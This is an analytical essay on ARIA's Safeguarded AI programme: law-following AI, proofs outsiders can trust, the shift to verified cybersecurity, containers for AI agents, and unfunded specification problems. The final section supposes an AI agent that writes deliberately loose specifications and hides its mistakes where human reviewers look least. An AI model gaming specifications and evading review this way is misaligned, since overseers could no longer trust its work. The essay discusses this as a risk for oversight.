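O'Keefe's team starts from rules that a society has already adopted. A law-following AI would refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal means to carry out legal ones. In August 2025, the team's institute held a workshop on the idea in Cambridge for more than forty scholars, with support from ARIA. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, argue that democratically enacted laws are a more legitimate source of constraints than moral principles. Laws also tend to be more precise, and there are established ways to settle disputes about them. If a law limited exhaust fumes near schools, for example, the engineers could have copied that limit into the dispatcher's specification without having to think of the after-club children.

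Many laws are harder to copy because they require only "reasonable" behaviour. The AI would have to predict what a court would decide, and its specification might look like this:

P(a court would find the action unlawful) ≤ p

Somebody would still have to choose p.

One proposal in the report comes closer to a numerical limit. An AI would count as unreasonable if it injured people more often than the average for all humans and AI systems doing the same work. Suppose humans cause 10 injuries per million hours and the leading AI system causes 4. While that system does a tenth of the work, the average is 9.4, so a rival system that causes 6 would pass. Once the leading system does nine tenths of the work, the average is 4.6 and the rival would fail. The standard becomes stricter as safer systems spread, but it starts from the injury rate people currently tolerate.

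Software that obeyed every law perfectly could also cause problems. O'Keefe and colleagues note that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules, and that some laws would have effects lawmakers never intended. Designers would also have to decide whether an AI should follow a law's wording or its purpose, which judges disagree about.

The work closest to a formal specification represents legal arguments as graphs, so that software can justify a conclusion step by step. Researchers have done this for American trade secret law and Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. But each conclusion is about particular facts, whereas the dispatcher's specification has to cover every trajectory the model allows.

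### Proofs that outsiders can trust

Agreement on a specification isn't enough if nobody outside the company can trust the proof. Ammann added this problem to the thesis in 2026. A regulator needs to know that the proof is about the dispatcher actually running the grid, but the operator may not want to reveal its network or its customers' data.

For the first problem, the operator could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the network, a short code that in practice changes if anyone alters the file. The regulator would compare the fingerprint in the proof with that of the network in use. The regulator would still need an inspector or secure hardware to report the second fingerprint accurately.

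For the second, Ammann mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose the company that can't inspect two directly connected substations on the same day now has three days for all 50. It claims to have a valid schedule but wants to keep it secret from saboteurs. The regulator has a map of the 80 lines between the substations. The two sides repeat these steps:

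1. The company randomly swaps the names of the three days throughout the schedule and seals each substation's day in a digital envelope.
2. The regulator picks a line at random.
3. The company opens the envelopes for the two substations on that line, and the regulator checks that the days differ.

The regulator learns nothing about the real schedule, because the names change every time. If no valid schedule exists, at least one of the 80 lines must fail in each round, so the company's chance of passing all 1,000 rounds is about 1 in 290,000. In principle, the operator could use the same idea to show that it has a valid certificate for the dispatcher while keeping the certificate and the network secret.

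Berrang, Giacobbe and Zhang lead a funded project on this problem. Giacobbe also worked on the neural certificates for computer hardware. ARIA chose the team through the 2024 call, so the project predates the thesis's account of the problem.

Ammann also asks which institutions could keep these systems accountable and let people contest them after deployment. Residents of the poorest district would need to learn that the specification limits only the average loss of supply, and who decided that. They would also need someone with the power to suspend the dispatcher's approval while the specification was under review. None of the six projects' stated subjects is accountability after deployment. Ovadya's and Petropoulos's teams study how AI organisations govern themselves, which could help. Courts might also hear some complaints if the specification came from the law.

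Privacy could make a challenge harder. If the operator keeps only the network secret, the residents can still examine the specification and the world model. If it also hides the world model, they can be sure that the proof is valid but can't check whether the world model describes their district accurately.

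## How the aim moved from physical harm to software security

ARIA originally planned to demonstrate systems like the grid dispatcher. It has since dropped the second round of funding for physical applications and committed £22m, more than a third of the programme's budget, to proofs about the security of software and hardware.

### From power grids to firewalls

The programme's original thesis, from early 2024, focused on AI systems that run physical operations. In Ammann's summary, a successful demonstration would help persuade others to allow powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. Dalrymple revised the thesis later that year to allow guarantees weaker than proof, but kept the focus on physical operations.

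For the Applications area, ARIA looked for organisations to use its gatekeeper in products for fields such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. Nine teams across the UK joined the first phase in April 2025, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

ARIA planned to give £18m to a single non-profit for the Machine Learning work. It first paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. In an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple said that shortly before applications closed, he told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not choose none of the applicants. He said the chief technology officer asked whether they could simply stop, and ARIA's chief executive agreed.

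At the same time, Dalrymple widened the toolkit beyond controllers for physical systems to cover software and hardware verification, groups of AI agents that people can audit, and more informal kinds of knowledge. His first idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections over the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once communicated over dedicated wires, and the move to the internet has exposed them to attack.

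In early 2026, ARIA announced that it would not open the second phase for physical applications. First-phase projects could run to their planned end, and ARIA was considering extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) reports that by 30 April, Dalrymple had handed over to Ammann after almost three years. ARIA normally appoints directors for three years, so the handover does not by itself suggest disagreement about the new direction.

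Ammann's thesis and the cybersecurity call followed in May. The call came out on the 20th, with £20m on offer. Dalrymple had wanted a field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds, whereas Ammann looks for benefits of hundreds of millions a year. By mid-October, ARIA had chosen eight cybersecurity projects, whose funding it puts at £22m. It had planned for fewer, with three to six teams building software and one attacking it.

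According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a rolling call for more building teams opened on 4 September, with a cut-off on 31 October and decisions due by 30 November. Each team can receive £2.5m to £3.5m. All the cybersecurity work ends in November 2027, so a team chosen on 30 November would have at most a year.

ARIA's programme page still listed Ammann as director in mid-October 2026. A later version leaves her out of the team list but keeps an older update announcing that she is taking over as director.

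### Eighty interviews about medicines

HASH, the company that leads the Interfaces work, also ran one of the first physical applications, on medicine supply chains. ARIA reports that the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains. The team then built a library of models of their processes and identified the most promising uses for AI with safety guarantees. HASH is now working with companies to build and test such systems. ARIA's summary doesn't mention a proof that any of these systems meets a specification.

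The number of interviews shows how much of the work comes before any mathematics. A supply chain has no source code to read, so a modeller has to learn how it works from the people who run it. Each of them knows only part of it, and they use the same words for different things.

Suppose a specification requires the probability of a hospital running out of a drug before the next delivery to stay below 2%. The hospital has 150 packs, uses 10 a day and keeps the last 50 for emergencies. There is an 8% chance that the delivery takes more than 10 days and a 1% chance that it takes more than 15. A warehouse manager, who thinks "running out" means an empty shelf, calculates a risk of 1%, so the delivery plan passes. A pharmacist thinks the hospital has run out once it has to open the emergency packs. By her definition the risk is 8%, so the same plan fails.

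An interviewer will discover that there are two definitions only by asking each person what "running out" means.

A library of models should reduce the cost for the next company, because refrigerated lorries and warehouses work in much the same way everywhere. It helps less with specifications, because two hospitals can use the same warehouse model and still disagree about what counts as running out of a drug. The modellers will have to repeat at least that part of the interviewing.

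ARIA wanted the first phase to prepare for deployment. That phase could show whether teams can write models and specifications for a working industry, and HASH's experience suggests that they can, though slowly. Testing whether a guarantee derived from such a model holds in practice requires a deployed system. Because the second phase was cancelled, that test depends on HASH's industrial partners and on any extensions that ARIA grants.

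### What the cybersecurity teams must declare

The teams that build software, which ARIA calls "blue teams", must each produce a component good enough for real use and prove its most important security properties in a form that a machine can check. In its call, ARIA also requires them to state clearly what each proof assumes. This includes the threat model (what an attacker can do) and the trusted computing base (the hardware and software that must work correctly for the proof to hold). The programme's other documents treat these assumptions, together with the specification, as the trust base.

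ARIA prefers components that many other systems depend on, such as gateways, operating systems and cryptographic libraries. It also suggested the software that runs AI models, and proof checkers. AI systems that search for proofs on a large scale will eventually find any error in a checker, because any proof the checker accepts counts as a success in the search, even a false one. Since the plan is to trust only the checker, someone needs to verify it.

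The work runs in eight-week cycles. A blue team builds and verifies for six weeks, then an independent red team attacks the result for one week. In the final week, both teams' findings inform the choice of the next target. At most eight cycles fit between 1 September 2026 and the end of November 2027.

ARIA planned for a red team to attack software that comes with a proof, because the specification may be incomplete, the threat model may omit a real route of attack, and the trusted computing base may fail in use. If the proof is valid, any successful attack must have exploited one of these weaknesses, so it shows where to look. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that there are none, especially after only a week. ARIA planned for the red team to handle three to five blue teams at a time, and more teams would mean less time for each unless ARIA also enlarged the red team.

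The blue teams keep ownership of their software but must publish their specifications and proofs, so outsiders can look for missing requirements even if they can't use the software.

### A rule about connections

One example in the call concerns WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted connections between devices. A private network built on WireGuard needs a "control plane", software that controls which devices may connect to each other and sends them the keys and addresses they need. ARIA suggested a verified control plane that would let authorised devices, and no others, find and reach the resources that a policy allows.

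Suppose a grid company uses such a network to connect engineers' laptops to the computers in its substations. The central requirement is:

for every laptop d and substation r: if d is configured to reach r, then d is enrolled and the policy allows d to reach r

This is an invariant, like the rule that two power stations' outputs must add up to 400 megawatts. The engineers prove that it holds when the network is empty and that every operation preserves it, including enrolling a laptop, changing its key and withdrawing its access.

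Suppose the operation that withdraws access removes a laptop from the list of enrolled devices but leaves it in the configuration for substation 14. The rule holds before the operation but not after it. This single step is a complete counterexample, and a programmer can see at once what to fix. By contrast, a counterexample to a limit on the probability of a blackout may have to be a large collection of trajectories.

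A control plane that never connects anybody would satisfy the rule, just as a dispatcher that never acts satisfies the harm formula. ARIA's example therefore requires exactly the connections that the policy allows. The engineers must also prove the converse, that the control plane configures an enrolled laptop to reach a substation whenever the policy allows it.

Timing is harder. If an engineer reports a stolen laptop while substation 14 is offline, the control plane withdraws the laptop's access immediately, but the substation still has the old configuration. The invariant then holds for the configurations that the control plane has computed, but not for those in use. Each substation could reject every laptop unless it has received a message from the control plane in the last ten minutes. That would protect the substation from the stolen laptop, but it would also lock out the engineers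 who need to repair the substation during a network failure. Choosing between ten minutes and ten hours means deciding how much risk is acceptable, much like choosing a limit on blackouts.

### Attackers in place of the weather

A limit on blackouts needs probabilities for wind, demand and equipment failures, but the rule about laptops doesn't use probabilities. Attackers choose what to do and change their plans when the defences change, so past attacks are a poor guide to the probability of the next one. The proof therefore covers everything the threat model allows an attacker to do. The Theory teams apply the same worst-case reasoning to Knightian uncertainty.

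The threat model plays the same role for software as the world model does for the grid, but it is much shorter and doesn't require estimates such as how many households will buy heat pumps. In the WireGuard example, the attacker may read or alter messages to and from the control plane, try to enrol an unauthorised device, or control one legitimate device. The proof assumes that the encryption works and that whoever issues identities gives them to the right people.

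The engineers can also examine the control plane's source code, which largely determines what the control plane does, whereas a proof about a battery relies on a model that somebody made to describe it. If a proof about the code fails, the team can change the code and try again the same afternoon.

The word "largely" matters because a processor doesn't run source code. A compiler translates it into machine instructions, and the translation can introduce faults. The processor may also behave differently from what the compiler's developers expected. ARIA says manufacturers usually specify a processor's instructions in hundreds of pages of prose, with ambiguities that emerge when two processors behave differently. It wants teams to extend their proofs down through these layers. Once teams verify a layer, they no longer have to assume it works correctly, but verifying it requires a precise specification,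 which they often have to write themselves because none exists.

### A proven box around an unproven agent

ARIA says the eight funded projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Containment is closer to the programme's original aim, and it shows how the subject of the proof has changed.

Under the gatekeeper design, the verifier had to establish that the AI agent itself would behave acceptably in the modelled world. For a container, a specification might read:

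whatever the program inside does, it can change only the listed files and contact only the listed addresses

The phrase "whatever the program inside does" includes the AI agent in the threat model. The proof is about the container's code, so it doesn't require anyone to understand the agent. A more capable agent doesn't require a new proof as long as the container's assumptions still hold, which is a large advantage when developers replace their models every few months.

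If the grid's dispatcher runs in the container, the power stations' addresses must be on the list, because the dispatcher's job is to send them instructions. The container can stop the dispatcher from editing the world model or replacing its own network after a check, but it can't stop it from sending a series of permitted instructions that overload a line and black out the country.

The engineers could add rules about the content of the instructions, for example that no station may be told to produce more than 400 megawatts. But to exclude every dangerous combination of instructions and still supply enough electricity, they would need the model of the grid again.

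A security proof still helps anyone who wants to prove physical safety. A proof that the dispatcher will not cause a blackout assumes that its instructions reach the stations unaltered and that nobody else can send instructions in its name. Verifying the network software would prove these assumptions, but a proof about blackouts would not show that the network is secure.

### What a perfect proof leaves out

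ARIA limits its claim to what it calls "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist only of sending data to a machine. It excludes attacks that deceive people, misconfigured systems, tampering with suppliers' products, and information leaks through physical effects such as power consumption. If an administrator approves the wrong laptop, that changes the policy, and the control plane will enforce the new policy.

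Within those limits, ARIA argues that defenders have a natural advantage. A program can do only what its code allows, so if a team can specify all of its acceptable behaviour and prove that it never does anything else, attackers have nothing left to find. The argument is valid, but such a specification is hard to write because it has to include requirements that nobody has thought of yet, like the diesel exhaust that the grid's engineers left out of their definition of harm. This is less of a problem for software because some faults, such as writing outside the program's own memory, are wrong in almost any program. Teams can rule out this whole class of faults without knowing much about what the program is for.

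ARIA estimates that 30% to 40% of cyberattack losses are pure cyber. It calculates total losses by taking a European Commission figure of £5 trillion for 2020 and assuming that losses kept doubling every five years, which gives £10 trillion for 2025. Pure cyber losses would then be £3 trillion to £4 trillion a year. ARIA claims that a robust solution would be worth at least £1 trillion. To be worth that much, it would have to prevent a quarter to a third of these losses, or half to two thirds if losses had stayed at their 2020 level. The £1 trillion is the value of solving the problem worldwide, not of verifying eight components.

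The benefit of verifying one component depends on where it is in the system. Suppose a company has ten separate entry points, each with an independent 5% chance of a breach in a year. The chance of at least one breach is 40%. If a proof makes one entry point perfectly secure, the chance falls only to 37%, and probably not that far, because attackers will turn to the other nine. But if attackers must get through a single gateway to reach any of the ten, securing the gateway closes all ten routes. This is why ARIA prefers gateways and other choke-points.

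### The helicopter

The main precedent is HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme that the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Its teams built formally verified flight-control software, including for a manned helicopter, and expert red teams could not break it, as Ammann recounts in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. One verified component was seL4, a microkernel (the small central part of an operating system). Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. Dalrymple had already cited HACMS in the November interview, after ARIA announced her appointment but before she started.

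HACMS is good evidence that proofs about software can be worth having on real machines. It combined proof with attack, as the blue and red teams now do, and the attackers tried to exploit whatever the proofs had left out. But HACMS is not evidence about physical specifications. The attackers failed to take over a helicopter, which doesn't show that the helicopter will fly safely through a storm. Showing that would require a model of the helicopter and the air.

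HACMS also did not make such proofs quick to produce. Verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or about 340 lines per person-year. The verified compiler CompCert took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. ARIA expects a blue team to have two to four people. At seL4's rate, four people could verify about 160 lines in the six working weeks of a cycle. They would have to work almost 60 times as fast to verify something as large as seL4 in one cycle.

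The cybersecurity projects will therefore test whether AI can supply that speed. The test is useful and its result will be clear, because outsiders can count the verified lines and read the specifications. But faster proof search doesn't solve a problem that Ammann concedes in the same letter: a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and getting these right for real systems, at scale, "remains genuinely hard".

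### Whether AI companies would supply the missing abilities

Dalrymple cancelled the Machine Learning award because he expected general-purpose models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. He said in the interview that each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he had expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that estimates the length of tasks AI systems can complete, also supported his expectation.

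METR's measurements concern software research and development, so they support the prediction best in software, the field the programme now works in. Proof search is a fairly similar skill. In a test that ARIA cites, ordinary language models produced verified programs for 82% of the specifications in one proof language but only 27% in another. The models were given those specifications, though. To write one for a supply chain or a power grid, somebody first has to find out what the people who run it know, and much of that has never been written down for a model to learn. Companies that sell general-purpose models also have little reason to train grid controllers that are easy to verify.

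The decision to stop the award can be justified even if parts of the prediction turn out to be wrong. A new organisation with £18m would have been competing with companies that spend far more, and their next model might have overtaken its work within months. Dalrymple also had a plan to make his prediction come true. AI companies want difficult tasks to train their models on, and he hoped they would use the toolkit, whose proof checker gives feedback that is hard to cheat. Their models would then get better at the kind of proof the programme needs.

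The drawback is that the programme has no substitute for any ability the companies don't develop. The prediction is a reason to spend less on machine learning and more on tools, but not to choose software over power grids, because a better general-purpose model would help with both.

### Whether gatekeepers had lost their purpose

Ammann also writes that timely international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. She offers no evidence in the thesis that agreement has become less likely. She refers readers to the November interview for an account of the changes, but Dalrymple doesn't discuss international agreement there.

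The judgement may well be correct, but its implications are less clear than she suggests. Dalrymple had intended the demonstration to help create agreement. If governments are unconvinced that gatekeepers work, showing one succeed on a power grid might be more valuable than before. The word "timely" is important because a demonstration that finished in late 2027 would be too late if the decisions that matter were made earlier. A grid operator might also want a dispatcher with a safety guarantee regardless of what other countries agreed to do.

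ARIA makes a stronger argument in its announcement about the physical applications. It had hoped to show a way of offering AI that was much less risky than a general-purpose chat service. This assumed that developers might hold back AI that has both beneficial and dangerous uses, which ARIA says events have refuted. If anyone can already use such a model directly, a gatekeeper restrains only those who choose to go through it, which a criminal would not do.

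ARIA names no model in the announcement and supports the claim only by saying that AI advanced faster than it had projected. A developer can build a powerful model and restrict access to it, so capability doesn't guarantee availability. One release is enough to show that developers won't always withhold such models, but they may still withhold later, more dangerous ones.

If the claim is right, it is the best of ARIA's reasons for choosing security. Verified network software protects a substation from every attacker within the threat model, including those whose AI has no safeguards, and it works without anyone else's consent. The claim weakens the argument that physical applications would lead people to use powerful AI more safely in general. But it doesn't affect the other argument for them, that a country running its grid with AI needs to know the AI won't cause a blackout.

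### Whether software gives faster results

Dalrymple's remaining reason was that the programme had to have an effect sooner, because he now expected AI to change society earlier than he had thought. He said that feedback in information technology comes much faster.

Feedback on the proofs themselves comes faster in software security. A blue team finds out within minutes or hours whether a checker accepts its proof, and within eight weeks whether the red team has found a gap. A grid operator would have to wait decades for direct evidence that the grid meets a limit of one blackout in ten thousand days.

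It is less true of adoption. In her letter, Ammann explains that defenders are slow to repair known faults because they have old systems, can't interrupt important services, and can install changes only at certain times. A verified replacement has to overcome the same obstacles. ARIA therefore favours components that operators can add to an existing system without redesigning it. It will also judge teams partly on their plans for getting the software into use. If a team has made no move towards deployment within a year of finishing, ARIA may take over the commercial rights or require the team to release the software openly.

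Choosing the faster field also has a drawback for Dalrymple's original aim, which was to answer critics who said that nobody could formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. These critics could accept every proof the cybersecurity teams produce without changing their minds, because HACMS had already shown that engineers can specify and prove useful properties of software. ARIA's reasons for the move don't imply that the objection is correct, only that other work has become more urgent.

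Ammann still wants the programme to move from software to programs that run on several machines at once, then to hardware, and eventually to physical systems in areas such as energy, transport and medical devices. One of her open questions is whether to hold another call for applications in 2027. The cybersecurity call allowed 15 weeks between publication and the planned start of work. If a call for physical applications opened in the first week of January 2027 and followed the same timetable, its teams would have about eight months to work before the programme ended.

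## Specification problems the programme does not fund

The table lists the main problems in writing and checking specifications that the programme does not fund, what happened to each, and where ARIA or its directors recorded it.

| Problem | What became of it | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees in fields without agreed science, good measurements or predictability | Never in scope | Dalrymple's revised thesis |
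| Harm to physical systems that begins outside the AI system | Never in scope | Dalrymple's revised thesis |
| Coherent reasoning about probabilities in a large world model | Cancelled | ARIA's funding page |
| Training controllers that have a provably safer backup | Cancelled | ARIA's funding page |
| Upkeep of the toolkit after 2027 | Cancelled with the machine learning award | ARIA's 2025 call |
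| Learning from partly specified hypotheses, protocols between components, large neural networks | Theory projects closed | ARIA's project list |
| Drafting models and searching for proofs | Left to general AI progress | ARIA's November 2025 interview |
| Making AI agents reliable | Left to general AI progress | Ammann's thesis |
| Heat flow and similar physics, games between several players | Listed in 2024, but in no project description | Dalrymple's Theory call |

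### Advice on housing benefit

In his revised thesis, Dalrymple gave seven criteria for a first application. Two of them limit which specifications are worth writing. The field had to be known in principle, with broad scientific agreement and detailed enough measurements, and it had to be predictable, so that small differences in starting conditions would not make forecasts unreliable. He wanted the difficulty to come from the number of interacting parts.

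An AI system that advises a city council on housing benefit would probably fail both. Suppose the council is considering a cut, and its specification requires a less than 5% chance that more than 100 extra families lose their homes. Economists disagree about how far landlords would lower rents in response, so one model gives a 2% chance and another gives 30%. Measurements may not settle which model is right, because records often omit families who move in with relatives. The result could also depend on whether one large landlord decides to sell.

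The programme's mathematics can express this disagreement, since a world model can include both possibilities without ranking them. But a proof has to hold for both, so the AI could never show that the cut meets the limit. If economists disagreed as much about every other change, the only option left would be to change nothing.

Another criterion was that the data be free of systemic bias, or that the team have a plan for dealing with it. Dalrymple warned that in fields such as crime or social outcomes, bias can enter a model's numbers and structure in ways that are hard to notice, even if the model is fully transparent. For example, the council might count only evictions that go through the courts. If tenants in the poorest district usually leave before the hearing, the model will wrongly show that district as stable, and a valid proof based on the model will contain the same error.

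Dalrymple wrote that suitable fields would "likely" meet these criteria, so they were not strict requirements. His list of candidates included weather prediction, epidemics and the planning of research, each of which fits at least one criterion poorly. He was also choosing early demonstrations, not setting a permanent limit on what the mathematics could cover.

Dalrymple narrowed the specifications as well as the fields. During the programme, specifications were to concentrate on harm that arises within the system itself. The housing adviser is a poor fit here too, because it only produces text, and any harm depends on what councillors, landlords and tenants then do. The focus also leaves out much of what Dalrymple hoped for in the long run, which the Theory call described as AI systems that would reduce risks such as pandemics and climate change. Those risks begin outside any AI system.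 The cybersecurity projects have since departed from this focus, because their specifications are mainly about attackers outside the system.

Ammann is interested in scientific modelling, possibly in epidemiology, climate, biodiversity and macroeconomics, and wants models that people can combine, audit and use for important decisions. She says the goal in these fields is not certified autonomy. The council would therefore not get a proof that the cut was safe, but it might get a housing model that it could inspect, and a warning if one part of the model assumed that 1,000 families would arrive while another predicted that 2,000 would leave.

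So far this interest has no budget of its own. The only open call on ARIA's funding page is for cybersecurity. Weather services, health agencies and central banks already pay for models in these fields, but mainly to make forecasts rather than to prove that a decision meets a specification.

### Answers that fit together

In its 2025 call for the £18m award, which was later cancelled, ARIA asked for AI assistants for drafting models. It also asked for AI that could reason coherently about a world model, verify plans against a specification, and train controllers with a safer backup.

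Coherence means that the answers to related questions agree. Suppose an AI estimates that a power line has a 2% chance of failing tonight and that a failure would have a 30% chance of causing a blackout. The chance that the line fails and causes a blackout must then be 0.6%. If the AI answers 2% when asked for that figure directly, at least one of its three answers is wrong. If the limit were 1%, the dispatcher would pass at 0.6% but fail at 2%. A general-purpose model can give incoherent answers because nothing forces them to follow the rules of probability.

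Exact calculation would avoid the mistake, but it takes too long for a large world model. ARIA suggested two ways round this. One is amortised inference, in which developers train a neural network in advance on many situations drawn from the world model, to estimate answers to new questions almost instantly. The other is to use a network to choose where an exact algorithm searches first. A bad choice wastes time but can't produce a wrong answer, because the exact algorithm still computes the answer.

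Dalrymple put coherent reasoning at level 6 on the 0-to-10 scale for verifiers, just below the range he set for safety guarantees. Engineers could therefore have fallen back on it if they could not find a full proof.

The loss matters even where proofs are possible, because a certificate settles only one of the many questions people have when writing a specification. They may also want to know which failure contributes most to the risk, or whether the dispatcher could meet a stricter limit in a cold week. Fast and coherent estimates would let them try out a draft before anyone searched for a proof. At present they can run simulations, but these are slow for rare events and give no worst case when some probabilities are unknown.

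ARIA still funds part of this work in the Theory area. Alessandro Abate's project on certifying AI agents aims to connect exact solvers with statistical guarantees. Radu Calinescu's team at York is developing a framework for verifying models that combine several kinds of uncertainty, and plans to use data as well as expert knowledge. Neither project is tasked with training large AI systems to do the reasoning, or has the budget for it.

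Outside the programme, the closest work is probably at LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025 with philanthropic money. Bengio co-wrote the framework paper on guaranteed safe AI. LawZero is trying to build an AI that estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. This work is close to the reasoning part of the award, but not to the training of grid controllers.

### The price of a safer controller

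A backup controller has to be safe in any state where it takes over, but proving this for every possible state of a grid may be impossible. In the Theory call, Dalrymple favoured guaranteeing the backup's safety only for states that the main controller could reach within a short time.

Suppose a battery is charged to 500 megawatt-hours and the dispatcher can change that by at most 20 in five minutes. At the next check, the charge will be between 480 and 520. The verifier has to show that the backup could keep the grid safe starting from any charge in that range, but it doesn't have to consider an empty battery yet. If the battery later runs low, the verifier will have to examine low charges, and the backup will take over if the proof fails. Each proof is smaller than one covering every possible charge, but the verifier has to produce a new one every five minutes.

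Dalrymple also suggested using the verifier during training, a method called shielding. The verifier removes every action it would reject, so the dispatcher doesn't waste time learning about actions it could never take. But a dispatcher trained this way may depend on its shield. If an error in the world model lets a dangerous action through, the dispatcher may never have learned to avoid it.

The award was supposed to show that certified controllers could beat uncertified ones on both performance and robustness. Without that comparison, people also know less about how much performance they would give up to meet a specification. Limiting blackouts to one in 10,000 days instead of one in 1,000 might take 1% more fuel, or 20% more. Residents deliberating about the limit would want to know which, and finding out would require training controllers for both limits or estimating how they would behave.

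Real applications could have supplied some of these figures, but ARIA also cancelled the second phase of its work on applications. It had planned to spend £8.4m on that phase, after a first phase of £5.4m. Under its timetable, ARIA would have narrowed the choice to two to four fields in July 2026, with deployable products or pilots by the end of 2027.

The machine learning award would also have brought in money from elsewhere, because ARIA required applicants to have promises of at least £3.6m from other funders, conditional on winning. Nobody won, so those promises never took effect. General-purpose models may make up for the missing work on drafting and proof search, but they don't by themselves show residents the downsides of a stricter limit.

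### Listed problems without a project

ARIA's descriptions of the 22 Theory projects cover much of what Dalrymple listed in 2024, including Petri nets, Markov processes, probabilistic programs and sets of probabilities. None mentions partial differential equations, games or large language models. The descriptions are of planned work, so some teams may have taken up other topics since.

A partial differential equation describes something that varies over both space and time, such as the temperature along a cable. Software usually calculates the temperature at a finite number of points, but a specification that the cable must never exceed 90 degrees applies to its whole length. In an appendix to his thesis, Dalrymple asked for proofs that could use approximations with certified error limits. He also asked whether these approximations could include the ones that such software makes.

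Suppose the points are h metres apart, the temperatures at the points are exact, and the engineers know that the curvature of the temperature profile (how fast its slope changes) is never more than M. Then

temperature anywhere ≤ highest temperature at a point + Mh²/8

If M is 0.1 degrees per square metre, the points are 10 metres apart and the hottest point is at 88 degrees, the whole cable stays below 89.25 degrees and meets the limit. With points 20 metres apart, the formula guarantees only that the cable stays below 93 degrees, so the proof fails even though the cable may be safe. Real software also makes errors at the points themselves, and those errors need their own bounds.

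Mathematicians have long studied such error limits, but the programme lacks a way to use them in the same proof as random failures and unknown probabilities. Topos's plan to connect CatColab to software for physical systems could help engineers simulate a cable, but a simulation doesn't provide such a proof.

Games matter when several parties react to one another. Suppose two neighbouring companies each have a reserve power station. The risk of a blackout on a given evening is zero if at least one station runs and 2% if neither does. Each company has run its station on 99% of evenings, and each has a specification that allows a blackout risk of 0.1%. One company's AI calculates that it can close its own station, because the risk would be only 1% of 2%, or 0.02%. The other company's AI makes the same calculation, so both stations close and the risk rises to 2%, twenty times the limit.

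Both proofs were correct for a model in which the neighbour's behaviour was a fixed probability. Requiring a proof that held whatever the neighbour did would have prevented the mistake, but then neither company could ever have closed its station. In a game model, the neighbour also makes choices. The companies could then look for a better arrangement, such as taking turns, and check that neither would gain by breaking it.

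Language models raise a similar problem if people let AI assistants run their homes. A million households that might otherwise decide separately when to charge their cars could all charge at the same hour if they use copies of one assistant. Dalrymple wanted the programme's language to be able to describe language models, so that they could form part of a world model.

He also invited people who make mathematics videos and interactive tutorials to apply, because engineers would need to learn some unfamiliar mathematics. ARIA's list includes no project whose stated purpose is to make such material. This gap is small compared with the missing physics, but it affects whether anyone outside the Theory teams will be able to use their work.

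### What the closed projects were working on

Several of the seven Theory projects that ARIA marks as closed dealt with problems that still matter to the programme. A project's closure doesn't show that the problem was unimportant or that the team failed.

One such problem is the size of neural networks. Dalrymple wanted the language to handle a network with 100 million parameters in a way that let the proof use the network's internal structure, which is much harder than storing the network. By comparison, the networks that served as certificates for computer hardware typically had two hidden layers of 8 and 5 neurons. Stefano Gogioso's project was developing faster ways to analyse tensors, the large arrays of numbers that make up neural networks. The project has closed, but Ammann still wants the programme's language to expose this structure so that software can exploit it.

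Ohad Kammar's project in Edinburgh aimed to develop a common core for probabilistic models, in which other teams could embed their own languages. It used quasi-Borel spaces, a mathematical setting that can treat whole functions as random, which standard probability theory has trouble doing. Engineers may well need this. For example, a household's demand for electricity is a function of the price, and if that function is unknown, a model has to draw it at random from many possibilities. The project's closure narrows the range of approaches, but other teams still work on probabilistic programs.

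Vanessa Kosoy's project was about learning with partly specified hypotheses. A learner with an ordinary hypothesis has to predict everything, whereas one with a partly specified hypothesis might predict only that demand never rises by more than 10% in an hour. Kosoy's team wanted to prove limits on how badly such a learner could do. These results could help with the objection that every world model is inaccurate, because a system could learn a few reliable facts without a complete model. Sam Staton's project also covers sets of probabilities, but its description doesn't mention learning.

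Two more closed projects dealt with components that run at the same time. Suppose two AI agents each see that a battery holds 100 megawatt-hours, and each orders it to deliver 80. Each order is safe on its own, but together they total 160. Nobuko Yoshida's team was working on protocols that would prevent this, for instance by requiring an agent to reserve the energy and receive confirmation before giving an order. The team planned to include probabilities in the theory to cover cases where the confirmation sometimes gets lost. Alexandra Silva's team was extending a logic for programs that make random choices to cover such programs when they have several parts running at once.

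These closures are surprising because Ammann names concurrency as one of the areas she wants to extend the programme into. Alex Kavvos's project at Bristol may fill some of the gap. ARIA first listed it under a title about modal logic and now calls it *Event Structures as World Models*. An event structure records which events depend on each other and which can happen together, but it doesn't by itself include their probabilities.

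### Relying on the agents

Ammann ends her thesis with questions that the programme has yet to answer, including how far people can rely on the AI agents that write models, specifications and proofs. She says the programme will keep monitoring whether methods for making AI systems do what people intend still work as the systems become more capable or as developers change how they build them. Monitoring this costs much less than funding research on it, and the programme has no area for such research.

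The proof checker catches an agent's invalid proofs, but not its faulty specifications. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 clauses of a specification and ten are wrong. If people have time to check 50 clauses chosen at random, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one mistake.

Random checks also rely on the agent not trying to hide anything. If it has learned that looser specifications are easier to satisfy, its mistakes may be concentrated in the clauses people find hardest to read. More random checks would then be less useful than examining those clauses closely, or comparing them with clauses that a different company's model wrote from the same interviews.

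Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in 2025 to fund research on this problem, and the companies that build frontier models also study it. The programme can use their results but has little control over whether they arrive in time.

### Who maintains the toolkit

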